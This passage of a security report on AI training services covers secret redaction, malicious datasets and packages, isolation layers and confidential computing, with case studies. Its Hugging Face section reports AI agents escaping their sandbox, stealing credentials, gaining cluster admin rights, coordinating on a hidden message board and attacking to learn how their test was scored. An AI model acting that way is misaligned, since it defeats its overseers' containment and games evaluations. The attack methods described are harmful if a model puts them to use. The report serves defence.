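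Someone who steals a disk or a backup cannot read the data on it. Brightmoor can also withdraw the service's permission, after which it cannot unlock the stored copies, wherever they are. This is safer than asking the service to delete the copies and trusting that it did.

The arrangement does not stop a thief who acts through the running service. The service must be able to decrypt the chats to train on them, so an intruder who controls its programs or holds its credentials can also request a data key. Brightmoor's system returns the key because the request appears to come from a permitted user. If one data key covers the whole dataset, the theft of 40,000 chats shows up in Brightmoor's records as one ordinary request. The intruder could also wait for a real training job and copy the chats from the machine's memory, unless the hardware keeps them encrypted during the computation.

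Encryption would probably not have saved Uber's licence images either, if the credentials that the intruder used also allowed decryption.

### What these protections cost

Engineers who resist redaction and short retention reasonably object that redaction may make the model worse, and that once data is deleted, no one can use it to work out why a model went wrong.

There is little evidence on the first complaint. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company runs its own security models, argues that models can learn things from real traces that synthetic ones lack, such as how people recover from a failed command. He cites a study in which training a model on about 55,000 synthetic security examples cut its score for resisting hidden malicious instructions from 0.95 to 0.15. But security training tends to weaken a model's safeguards anyway, so the drop may have little to do with the examples being synthetic.

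Neither point shows that removing keys does harm. A key is a random string, so a model gains nothing by memorising it, and replacing it with a placeholder of the same length preserves the structure of the surrounding command. Careless redaction, however, can remove useful information. The recommended rules for Mayoral-Vilches's dataset strip out "flags", the strings that prove a tester has solved a practice exercise. Flags are also the best sign of which sessions succeeded, so an engineer who wants to train on successful sessions has to label them before redacting.

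Redacted traces can still be useful for evaluating coding agents. *SWE-WhatIf* used sessions partly from *SWE-chat*, which had already removed names and credentials, for this purpose. This does not establish how redaction affects training.

The second complaint is stronger, because if Brightmoor's model starts promising refunds, the quickest way to find out why is to search the chats it was trained on. Brightmoor can easily solve this for an uploaded dataset by keeping the original in its own storage. The service then needs to keep only the file's hash to confirm later which version it used.

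Traces from live use are more difficult because the company that collects them may hold the only copy. It could keep a random sample. If the owner of the million traces kept 1% of them, it would have 10,000 to study, and about 100 of those would contain a live key. The 99% scanner left the same number in the full set. Running the scanner on the sample would leave about one.

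## Datasets and software packages that run code inside the pipeline

A dataset can endanger a training service even if it contains no secrets, because the service has to open it. The program that opens it usually holds credentials for fetching files and saving results. If the dataset's author can get that program to run commands, those commands can use its credentials.

Software packages create the same problem as datasets. A training service depends on free packages that outsiders maintain, and each one runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. In both cases, the pipeline accepts an attacker's code as harmless data or trusted software and runs it in the same environment as its keys. In 2026, AI agents got into Hugging Face through a dataset, and criminals got into Mercor, a supplier of training data, through a package.

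### How a dataset can run code

A program can read Brightmoor's plain-text chats without running any code that comes with them. A hospital's scans may come in a format that ordinary software can't read, so the hospital might supply a loader, a small program that comes with the dataset and converts it into examples. If the service runs loaders, anyone who can upload a dataset can run a program on the service's machines without needing to find a bug.

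Templates are a less obvious way to run code. A configuration file might name each file "chats-{month}" and leave the server to fill in the month. Many template languages can also do calculations and call functions, so unless the server restricts them, someone can replace "month" with an expression that runs a system command.

File parsers, which turn a file's bytes into usable data, can have memory bugs. A malformed file may make such a parser return data from adjacent memory or run the attacker's instructions. Some file formats also have features that are safe on a scientist's laptop but unsafe on a shared server. For example, a file in HDF5, a format for large sets of numbers, can refer to another file on the same computer for part of its contents. A server that follows the reference opens the second file with the server's permissions and may show the contents to the uploader.

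Links in datasets carry a similar risk. Image datasets often contain only web addresses, from which the server downloads the pictures for the user. Because the server is inside the company's network, it may be able to open internal addresses that the user can't. This is another form of the confused deputy problem, called server-side request forgery. The usual defence is a list of permitted addresses.

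An attacker can use a link or a file reference to get a credential or a copy of the service's own software, even though neither runs code by itself. At Hugging Face, the agents started with a file reference and were running commands later the same day.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face's website shows the first rows of many datasets, and programs called workers open the datasets to produce these previews. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents used the workers to get into several of the company's internal clusters, which are groups of machines that run programs together.

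The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could download packages through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI later established that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, and those users' accounts had permission to upload.

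The first malicious dataset used the HDF5 feature, without running any code, to make a worker read its own environment variables and return them as rows of data. The variables included a credential for Hugging Face's production systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents got the worker's source code the same way. Hugging Face restricted which web addresses a dataset could point to, but the restriction didn't cover files on the worker itself, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

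Later that day, the agents hid a command in a template, and a worker executed it. They then installed a script that checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. They used Hugging Face's dataset service both to get in and to take information out. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

The workers ran on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a cluster. A cloud machine can get temporary credentials from a metadata service, an internal address that programs on the machine can often reach. According to the security company SecureLayer7, the agents took the machine's credentials from this service and used them to log in to the cluster as the machine. They also read secrets stored in the cluster. One stored object contained 136 keys, according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI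 agents*.

The agents got the most access from a shared account that connected several clusters. According to noze, somebody had mistakenly given it full administrator rights, so one stolen credential was enough to control all of those clusters. OpenAI reports only that the agents gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and started a privileged program in another. Either way, they went from a single worker to administrative access in multiple clusters in less than 13 hours. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.

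Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face reconstructed failed. An agent can keep trying through thousands of failures if each attempt takes few resources.

#### What the agents took, and why

The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related set of exercises, CyberGym. They also read records of search queries and downloaded four private code repositories. They proposed a change in one private repository. This triggered an automated test, but the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face checked its published packages and found them clean.

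The losses were small largely because the agents were looking for something other than customer data. A thief seeking that data might have taken far more with the same credentials.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board in Artifactory, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they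 had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

This explanation fits the small losses and is based on the agents' own messages and reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, so they used AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these AI agents as often unreliable.

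#### How the companies responded

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its investigation, which helped show that the companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed the connection the next day. It shut down the exercises, removed Artifactory from the research environment and stopped all work with the model mainly responsible.

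In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reports that it closed the vulnerabilities in its dataset software, rebuilt the machines that the agents had controlled, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on which programs its clusters would run. It also advised all users to replace their access tokens. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in those logs from leaving the company.

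### LiteLLM and Mercor

In March 2026, criminals put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to AI providers. Its developers had been checking the software with Trivy, a security scanner that the attackers had already compromised. They believe LiteLLM's compromise began there, according to their statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Willison (2026) suggests that the altered scanner probably exposed LiteLLM's credential for PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

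The attackers, TeamPCP, used that credential to publish version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, according to the security company Integrity360. The second version was more dangerous because its code ran whenever Python started, even in a program that never used LiteLLM. Willison lists the files it searched, including those that held database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and histories of typed commands, where people sometimes leave keys. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the code also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters.

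FutureSearch found the malicious code partly by luck, because a bug made the code start copies of itself until one of the company's machines crashed. When users discussed the problem on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the attackers flooded the discussion with automated messages and used a stolen account to close it. Someone who checked the page for confirmation could easily have thought the problem was a false alarm.

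It is unclear how long people could download the two versions. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM and are well placed to know, put it at about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*. But in Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch discovered the code 69 minutes after the first release. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00. Even 40 minutes could have affected many companies, because LiteLLM was present in more than a third of the cloud environments covered by Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights*.

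#### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and it is worth $10 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The security company Halborn reports that the malicious LiteLLM code gave the attackers credentials for Mercor's systems, which they used to get into its internal tools and steal data.

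Mercor confirmed the breach, which Nolan reported may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that a class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people, and that the attackers may have learned how Mercor's customers train their models. They could have learned this without accessing a model, because the tasks that an AI company sets for experts, and its rules for grading their answers, reveal what it wants its next model to learn.

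Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its private datasets, and said that its users' data was unaffected, according to Benzinga. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating. Anthropic declined to comment, according to a report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. Mercor strongly disputes the claims in the lawsuits against it, some of which concern its monitoring of contractors' computers rather than the breach.

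The credentials TeamPCP stole remained dangerous after the package was deleted. Wiz found that other groups used them in attacks, in some cases weeks or months later. In at least one case, the extortion group Lapsus$ threatened a company whose systems attackers had first entered with a key stolen in a TeamPCP campaign.

### Refusing code in datasets

A training service can accept only formats that contain plain values, and reject loaders and templates. At Hugging Face, this would have blocked the method the agents used to run their first command, but it would not have stopped them from reading the worker's environment variables, because the HDF5 file they used for that contained no code.

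Hugging Face's first notice described both openings as ways to run code. Eleven days later, its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) made clear that the first opening had only disclosed files, as the security software company Elastic notes. A service that based its defences on the first notice might have banned code and still accepted the file that exposed the credentials, so the ban also has to cover references to files outside the dataset.

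The rule puts no burden on Brightmoor, but the hospital would have to run its loader on its own machines and upload the converted scans. Each time it changed the loader, it might have to convert and upload everything again. Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, points out that both openings existed for users' convenience. Chizhik argues that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls they would use for a build server, a machine that automatically compiles and tests other people's code.

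### Parsing in a disposable sandbox

A service can keep supporting custom loaders by running them in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. A trusted program copies the hospital's dataset and loader into a new virtual machine with no credentials and no network connection. The loader converts the scans and saves the results in one folder. The trusted program then collects the results, checks that they contain only plain values and destroys the machine.

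Isolating the workers that open datasets, and keeping secrets out of them, is the protection most likely to have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion. The template could still have run a command, but the worker's environment variables would have contained no useful secrets, and the command could not have downloaded further instructions or contacted the metadata service. According to Kaspersky, the workers had no sandbox or adequate isolation.

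A sandbox can still fail if the code inside it can reach outside services. OpenAI's agents were also sandboxed, and they escaped through the package store that OpenAI had let them use. A sandbox for parsing can be stricter, because the service can install everything the loader needs beforehand and then remove the network connection.

Starting a new machine takes time. If a service receives 10,000 datasets a day and each machine takes five seconds to start, the extra work is

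10,000 × 5 seconds = 50,000 seconds ≈ 14 machine-hours a day

These numbers are invented, but if they are roughly right, the delay would matter little to a company that runs large GPU clusters. Users who want an instant preview will notice it more. Loaders that download files as they run will fail unless the user lists the files in advance and a separate program fetches them. These drawbacks seem acceptable for keeping custom loaders, and the approach is less restrictive than a ban.

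A parsing sandbox would not have helped Mercor, because a gateway such as LiteLLM needs credentials and a network connection to work. But a company could restrict where the gateway sends data. The attackers had registered a web address resembling LiteLLM's own to receive what they stole. If the gateway had been able to connect only to the AI providers it uses, the malicious code could not have sent anything to that address. This restriction would be harder to impose on a programmer's laptop.

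### Blocking the metadata service

Hugging Face blocked workers across the whole cluster from reaching the metadata service only after the intrusion, according to noze. If it had done so earlier, the agents could not have taken the machines' credentials through that service.

A block would probably have slowed the attack without stopping it, because the agents had other ways to get credentials. The first credential they stole came from an environment variable. Later, they used a worker's own Kubernetes credential to read the secret for the shared account.

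In at least one case, narrow permissions limited an agent that had obtained a machine's credentials. It could read details of that machine, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider lists and for stored secrets, restrictions that the shared account did not have.

Blocking the service causes users little inconvenience, but if a hospital's loader uses the machine's credentials to fetch scans from a storage bucket, the hospital will need an alternative, such as workload identity federation or a trusted program that fetches the scans first. Blocking the service would not have protected the passwords and keys that the LiteLLM malware found in ordinary files.

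### Pinning and hashing packages

Pinning a package means specifying the exact version to install, so that the system doesn't install new releases automatically. A service can also record the package file's hash and reject any file that doesn't match.

The LiteLLM case is direct evidence for pinning. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles a program with the packages it needs, were unaffected because the image used pinned versions. If Mercor had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM everywhere, the malicious releases would not have reached it. LiteLLM might also have avoided the altered Trivy scanner by pinning it to a previously checked hash.

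OpenAI's agents attempted a related attack on OpenAI itself. They got Artifactory to store their own container image under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program used the substitute. A program that requested the image by hash instead of by name would have rejected it.

Recording the hashes of good files is more reliable than keeping a list of bad ones. Wiz reports that in June, a malware campaign called Miasma encrypted its code differently for each infection, so no two infected packages had the same hash. Pinned hashes would still have blocked every infected package, whereas a list made from earlier infections would have missed each new one.

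But someone eventually has to update the pin. An engineer who updated it to LiteLLM 1.82.8 on the morning of 24 March would have recorded the malicious file's hash, and every later check would have passed. The attackers had published the file with LiteLLM's real credential, so its origin would have looked legitimate.

Pinning would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face's workers, because the agents exploited software that the company had installed on purpose. For users with custom loaders, the main drawback is maintenance. If a loader needs a package version that the service hasn't approved, its author may have to wait for approval or rewrite the loader.

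### Waiting before installing new versions

Engineers can reduce the risk of a bad update by waiting before they install it. Wiz recommends a "cooldown" in which a company refuses any package version less than 24 hours old. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for less than six hours, so this rule would have kept them out of Mercor even if the company had not pinned any package versions.

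Waiting a day before installing a new package gives security companies time to examine it. Wiz says it can identify significant compromises within minutes, without relying on a customer to suffer one first. The wait therefore depends less on another company installing the package and discovering the problem, as FutureSearch did here when the malware crashed a machine. If detection relied only on such discoveries and every company waited a day, a quieter attack might just surface a day later.

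Waiting a day to install updates can help avoid a possible attack, but it also delays security fixes. In the first half of 2026, LiteLLM had two flaws that let people get around its access controls, and another that attackers were already exploiting. A company that applied the rule without exceptions would have stayed exposed to a known attack for an extra day. A day's delay does almost no harm for most updates, but a better rule lets an engineer approve an urgent security fix early, after checking what it changes.

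### Checking data before it enters the training store

New datasets can go into a holding area that no training job can read. The service checks each one there and copies it to the training store only if it passes. The checks might cover the file format, embedded code, links, references to other files and credentials in the text.

A rule that datasets may refer only to their own files would have blocked the first malicious upload at Hugging Face. But checks can stop only the attacks their authors anticipated. The company already checked web addresses, and the agents succeeded because nobody had thought to check local paths. The checking program also has to open the file, so it can be attacked like any other parser and should itself run in the sandbox.

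A strict check will occasionally reject the hospital's valid files. A scan may store its image and description in separate files, and the check could flag the link between them as an attack. Someone at the service then has to review the case, or the hospital has to repackage its files.

These checks do little against theft at a supplier, such as the one at Mercor. They are more useful when a customer starts accepting a breached supplier's data again. The reports about Mercor concern stolen data, but an intruder with access to a supplier's systems may also be able to change the data it delivers. The customer can compare files that existed before the breach with hashes made at that time, but has to check the examples in newer files for poisoning.

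## Keeping customers' jobs apart from each other and from the operator

A sandbox for opening datasets keeps risky files away from a training service's credentials. The service also has to isolate customers' jobs from each other and from the systems that run them. Some customers also want to keep the service's staff out of their jobs.

### What separates one job from another

Isolation comes in layers, and every layer leaves something that jobs still share.

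| Layer | What it separates | What jobs still share |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Running programs, each with its own memory | The operating system and often the same files |
| Container | Programs packaged with their own files and a restricted view of the machine | The kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles all access to files and hardware |
| Virtual machine | Simulated computers, each with its own kernel | The physical machine and the hypervisor, the program that divides it up |
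| Dedicated hardware | Whole physical machines | The network, the storage and the control system |
| Network | Groups of machines, with rules on which may connect | Whatever the rules allow, such as a package store |
| Control system | Customers' jobs and credentials, by checking which program asks for what | The control system itself, which schedules every job |

Several weak barriers can combine into a strong one. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of escaping a container, a 10% chance of escaping the virtual machine around it, and a 10% chance of getting past the network rules. If the barriers fail independently, the chance of getting through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

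But the control system can reach every job without breaking through any of these barriers. If the intruder also has a 2% chance of obtaining a credential that the control system trusts, the total risk is

1 − (0.999 × 0.98) ≈ 2.1%

A fourth barrier of the same strength would reduce the total only to about 2.0%. With these invented numbers, almost all of the remaining risk lies in the control system, so a service has more to gain from securing that system than from adding more barriers around its jobs.

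### Why training services strain the barriers

Most online services run only their own code on customers' data, but a training service often runs its customers' code too. Brightmoor's scoring program is one example. Even a model can carry code, because some common file formats allow instructions that run when a program loads the file. Wiz's *SAPwned* argues that AI services are especially prone to isolation flaws for this reason.

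GPUs make the problem worse. They are too expensive to leave idle, so if Brightmoor's job needs one GPU in a machine with eight, the service will want to rent out the other seven. Containers are a quick way to share the machine with little overhead, but a container can only use a GPU through driver software on the host (the machine it runs on), and that software has extensive rights there.

The scheduler, the part of the control system that assigns jobs to machines, needs wide access because it has to find any customer's dataset, supply the credentials for it, start the program and store the result.

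A service can avoid the first of these problems by leaving customers' code on customers' machines, as Fireworks does with its Training API. The service then runs only its own software, although customers' jobs still share GPUs and a scheduler.

### Railway, October 2026

Railway, which hosts applications for developers, suffered an intrusion in October 2026. Like an AI training service, it runs customers' code on shared machines and stores their keys, so the intrusion tested many of the same barriers.

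When a customer submits new code, Railway runs a build, which turns the code into a ready-to-use program. At the time, several builds could run on one virtual machine, separated by software barriers. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) dates the first escape to 07:28 UTC on 20 October, when the attacker used a previously unknown flaw to read some of the host's files. One of these files contained a credential that build servers used to deliver finished programs.

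The attacker tried this credential on various internal systems, at first without success. But Temporal, the software that scheduled the steps of each build, accepted it as proof that the attacker's requests came from a trusted program. Temporal's task history included the environment variables that customers had supplied for their builds. The attacker read the histories of 353 builds, according to iTnews. One was a build of Railway's own support site, and because the credential could also fetch saved copies of code, the attacker copied the repository that held the code for many of Railway's services.

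At 13:58, six and a half hours after the escape, an alert about unusual requests reached an engineer. Railway halted builds, fixed the flaw, replaced the credential at 17:28 and restricted which systems the build servers could contact. It believed it had contained the attack and let customers build again. The attacker tried to escape from another build and failed, so the repair worked. However, Railway didn't yet know that the attacker had its source code.

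In that code, the attacker found a misconfigured identity binding, a rule about which program may act under which identity. The mistake gave the attacker temporary cloud credentials, which led to a database of customers' encrypted variables and the means of decrypting them, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges*. Railway shut the attacker out at 09:24 on 21 October, about 26 hours after the first escape.

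#### The losses

The attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. The attacker also took tokens for accounts, such as GitHub, that 1,852 users had linked to Railway. Database logs show that the attacker searched for variables with names that matched AI providers' keys and favoured customers who had stored many variables.

Railway estimates that thieves used about $740,000 worth of AI with the stolen keys. That averages $7.40 for each of 100,000 workspaces, but a much smaller number of customers probably received most of the bill. AWS and Google had begun to issue refunds when Railway published its report, but OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, refused. Railway has promised to cover what the providers don't refund. The total loss may be larger, since Read and McCarthy relay an allegation on social media that thieves used keys stored at Railway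 to steal about $371,000 in cryptocurrency.

Customers whose variables stayed safe were also affected. On 21 October, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026) advised every customer to replace every key stored at Railway. Railway had paused all deployments at the time, so customers could not release new versions of their software. It restored builds for everyone late the next day.

#### Which barriers mattered

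Running each build in its own virtual machine would have isolated the builds from each other better. But it would have stopped this attack only if Railway had also removed the credential from the machine, because the attacker needed the credential, not another customer's build. A credential that could deliver only one build's result would have been much less useful to the attacker.

Temporal could have checked whether a build server needed to read other builds' histories, or Railway could have deleted customers' variables from the histories once a build finished. Either change would have protected the 353 builds. The first would probably have protected the source code as well, since the attacker found the support site's build through Temporal.

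A hosting platform needs a system that can decrypt data in order to start its customers' programs, and encryption did little once the attacker had reached that system. Railway offers "sealed" variables, which nobody can read back through its website or API. These protect a customer whose login is stolen, but they offer much less protection from an intruder inside the platform, because Railway still supplies the values to builds and deployments.

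It isn't clear whether a working barrier, the attacker's interest in AI keys, or the eviction protected the other 98% of workspaces. The attacker's speed is also a bad sign for layered defences, which are useful partly because they give defenders time to respond while an intruder gets past each layer. Railway thinks the attacker used AI agents running on models with their safety restrictions removed, although it published no evidence for this. If agents can search a company's whole code for mistakes overnight, each additional layer gives defenders less time than it used to.

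### Isolation flaws in AI services

Security researchers have found similar weaknesses in services built for AI. The companies fixed the flaws below after the researchers reported them.

Containers have failed at the point where they connect to the GPU. Many cloud services make this connection with Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which runs a helper program with full rights on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw that let a container influence how this helper started. A customer could use the flaw to take over the host, then read or alter the data and models of every other customer on it. Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025, and Nvidia announced a fix in July.

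It was the second serious flaw of this kind in Nvidia's toolkit. Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, describe escapes from containers at Replicate, which runs AI models, and at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. They advise companies not to rely on containers alone, and to add virtual machines or a tool such as gVisor, which handles most of a container's requests itself before they reach the host's kernel. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine is the better choice where the service can afford it, because someone who used either Nvidia flaw would then have taken over only the machine they were already renting.

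Wiz's researchers uploaded a model to Hugging Face that ran their commands when the service loaded it. Dark Reading's *Critical Bugs Put Hugging Face AI Platform in a 'Pickle'* reports that common configuration mistakes then let them obtain secrets that could have given them access to other customers' work on the same cluster. TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* reports that an attacker could also have changed other people's models through the company's shared store of container images. Hugging Face fixed these problems in 2024. Two years later, OpenAI's agents got from a dataset worker to several of Hugging Face's clusters, so fixing one route into a shared cluster had not made it safe from programs that ran there later.

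The researchers got further at SAP AI Core, which trains and runs models for businesses. Starting as an ordinary customer, they bypassed the software that restricted their job's network connections and reached SAP's internal network, SC Media reports. They eventually gained administrator rights over the cluster and could read customers' AWS and Azure credentials. SAP patched all five flaws on 15 May 2024, according to SecurityWeek.

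#### Google's Vertex AI

A job can also have too much access without breaking out of its isolation. In 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* showed that a custom training job on Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models, ran under a Google-managed identity. That identity could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's project, so anyone with permission to start a training job had access to all of that data.

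Unit 42 also deployed a malicious model that copied the other models in the project, including adapters that even their owner could not export through Google's website. The tests stayed within one customer's project, so the flaws exposed a company's teams to each other, not to other companies. They would still matter to a hospital that keeps its research models and patient records in the same project. Google fixed both flaws.

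In March 2026, Unit 42 reported a flaw in Google's software that did let an attack cross from one customer to another. When a customer uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, the software made up a bucket name from the customer's project name and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed but not who owned it. According to Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, an outsider could create the bucket first, receive the victim's model and swap it for a malicious one. In Unit 42's test, the swap was complete 1.4 seconds after the upload, and Google's service read the replacement a second later.

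Once the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code could steal an access token from the machine. The token belonged to a service account with the same name as the one in the 2024 research. Google had fixed the specific flaws from 2024, but two years later the token could again read the models from the victim's other deployments.

Google added a random part to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. The fixes are in software that users install themselves, so they protect only customers who update it on every machine that uploads models. This was the second Vertex AI flaw that year to involve predictable bucket names (The Hacker News, 2026). The first, which Google patched in February, also allowed one customer to run code in another's environment.

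A virtual machine or a dedicated GPU would not have prevented the hijacked upload, because no job left its environment and the customer's own software uploaded the model to a stranger's bucket. The simplest defence was to specify a bucket that the customer already owned.

These discoveries are weak evidence of how common such flaws are. Most come from two security companies that went looking for flaws, and nobody publishes a list of the services they tested without finding any.

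### Hiding a job from the operator

None of the layers in the table protects a customer from the service itself. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on the host, including a running job's data, keys and weights. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this.

The processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory with a key that it creates and never releases. The hypervisor can still start and stop the machine, but it can read only encrypted data from the machine's memory. A GPU that supports this protection blocks the host from reading the GPU's memory and exchanges data with the protected machine over an encrypted connection.

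Brightmoor could not tell from encryption alone which program was using its chats, so the hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of what is running. When the protected machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Brightmoor's key-management system checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version Brightmoor has approved. If they match, the system sends the key that decrypts the chats, in a form that only this machine can open.

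This closes a gap in the arrangement where the customer holds the master key. An intruder with the service's credentials can no longer get the data key unless the request comes from the approved software on genuine hardware.

#### What the operator can still learn

The service can still see when a job runs, how long it takes and roughly how much data goes in and out. It can also read any checkpoint that the protected machine saves unencrypted.

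Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. If the approved version contains a compromised package, the hash will match and the malicious code will run inside the protected machine, where it can read the chats. Brightmoor also needs a reason to approve a version. It could read the code or rely on an outside auditor who has, but it would have to do this again for each new release, which few small companies will manage.

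The hardware also does not protect the operator's own secrets. At Railway, the attack started with a credential in a file on the host, outside any customer's job.

#### What it costs

How much the protection slows a job depends mainly on how much data moves between chips, because the hardware has to encrypt the data at one end and decrypt it at the other. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured the slowdown in 2024 on Nvidia's H100 GPU. The protection slowed typical requests to a trained language model by less than 10%, and it made almost no difference for the largest models.

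Protection slows training much more when the work is spread over several GPUs, because they have to exchange data after every step to combine their results. In early 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California trained models on four protected GPUs. Each step took 8 times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. At the average slowdown, a run that costs $1,000 without protection would cost about $8,000 with it.

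Brightmoor could avoid most of this slowdown because its small adapter fits on one GPU, but a company training a large model across hundreds of H100s could not. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt the connections between GPUs in hardware, and Nvidia says they run at nearly full speed. If that holds for training, the slowdown is no longer a good reason to refuse the protection on new machines.

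#### TEE.fail

Attestation can be trusted only if the keys that sign it stay secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted these keys from servers with current Intel processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between a server's memory and its main board and recorded the encrypted data that passed through.

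The attack relied on a shortcut in the memory encryption. If a program writes the same value to the same place twice, the encrypted result is the same. By watching for repeats, the researchers could work out a program's secrets, including the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can forge a statement that a job is running on protected hardware when it is running on an ordinary computer. The researchers showed that this also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, so a customer could send data to an unprotected GPU and receive an apparently valid statement that it was safe.

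Intel and AMD treat attacks that need physical access as out of scope for their products. This is reasonable if the threat is a remote intruder. None of the people who broke into Fireworks, Railway or Qubole is known to have touched a server, and TEE.fail would not have helped them. But customers often buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the operator, and an operator with its own data centre has physical access to every machine.

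If a training service rents its machines from a cloud provider, its engineers control the software but can't open the servers. The protection still helps here, because Brightmoor can send its chats to a small company it barely knows and rely on the cloud provider to guard the building. The attestation alone does not show where the machine is, so Brightmoor also needs the provider to confirm that the machine is in that building.

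### Choosing where the job runs

A customer can share a service's machines, rent machines that no other customer uses, or run the job in its own cloud account.

Sharing is the cheapest option. At an invented price of $3 per GPU-hour, a one-hour job on one GPU costs Brightmoor $3. The service also has staff who can repair every machine at once when somebody finds a flaw like the one in Nvidia's toolkit, while a customer that runs its own machines has to notice the announcement and install the fix itself. The greatest danger is that a mistake in the control system can expose all the customers at once. Brightmoor should probably share, provided that it first removes what it can from the chats and the service gives each customer a separate virtual machine.

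Dedicated machines prevent attacks that start from another customer's job on the same hardware. At $3 per GPU-hour, the one-hour job costs $24 on an eight-GPU machine, while reserving that machine for a 720-hour month costs $17,280. This can make sense for a company that trains all the time. But the same scheduler usually controls both dedicated and shared machines, so a dedicated machine would not stop an intruder who had reached the system that holds everyone's variables, as happened at Railway. Before paying for a dedicated machine, a customer should ask what the control system can read.

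Running the job in the customer's own account gives the customer the logs, control of the network rules and the power to cut off access without asking anybody. It is the best choice for the hospital with its scans, if the hospital has engineers who can manage it. However, where the machines are matters less than who can control them. In the thefts from Uber and from the Qubole customers that Morrow and colleagues investigated, the data were in the customer's own cloud environment, but the supplier's credentials gave access to it.

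The customer can avoid this by installing the service's software in its own account and giving the supplier no permanent access. When something breaks, an employee can let one of the supplier's engineers in for an hour and watch what they do. Repairs will take longer, and the supplier may charge more for them. The customer also has to keep its own jobs apart. With default permissions like those at Vertex AI in 2024, any colleague who could start a job would be able to reach the hospital's scans, even with the scans in the right account.

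## Theft of model weights and unfinished checkpoints

Isolation protects a training job while it runs, but the files the job saves can stay in storage for months. The October intruders at Fireworks AI reached some customers' incomplete models. The value of such a file to a thief depends on its type, and a small file can be worth as much as a large one.

### What a thief can do with each file

A thief who has a full set of weights can run the model on rented machines indefinitely, because nobody can revoke a copied model as they would an access key. The thief can also retrain it, for example to remove its safety restrictions.

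An adapter is only a correction to another model. The most common way to make one, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a layer's weights W and trains two thin tables of numbers, A and B, so that the layer becomes

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A and B, which are useless without W, together contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers if each is 16 numbers wide, less than 1% as many as W.

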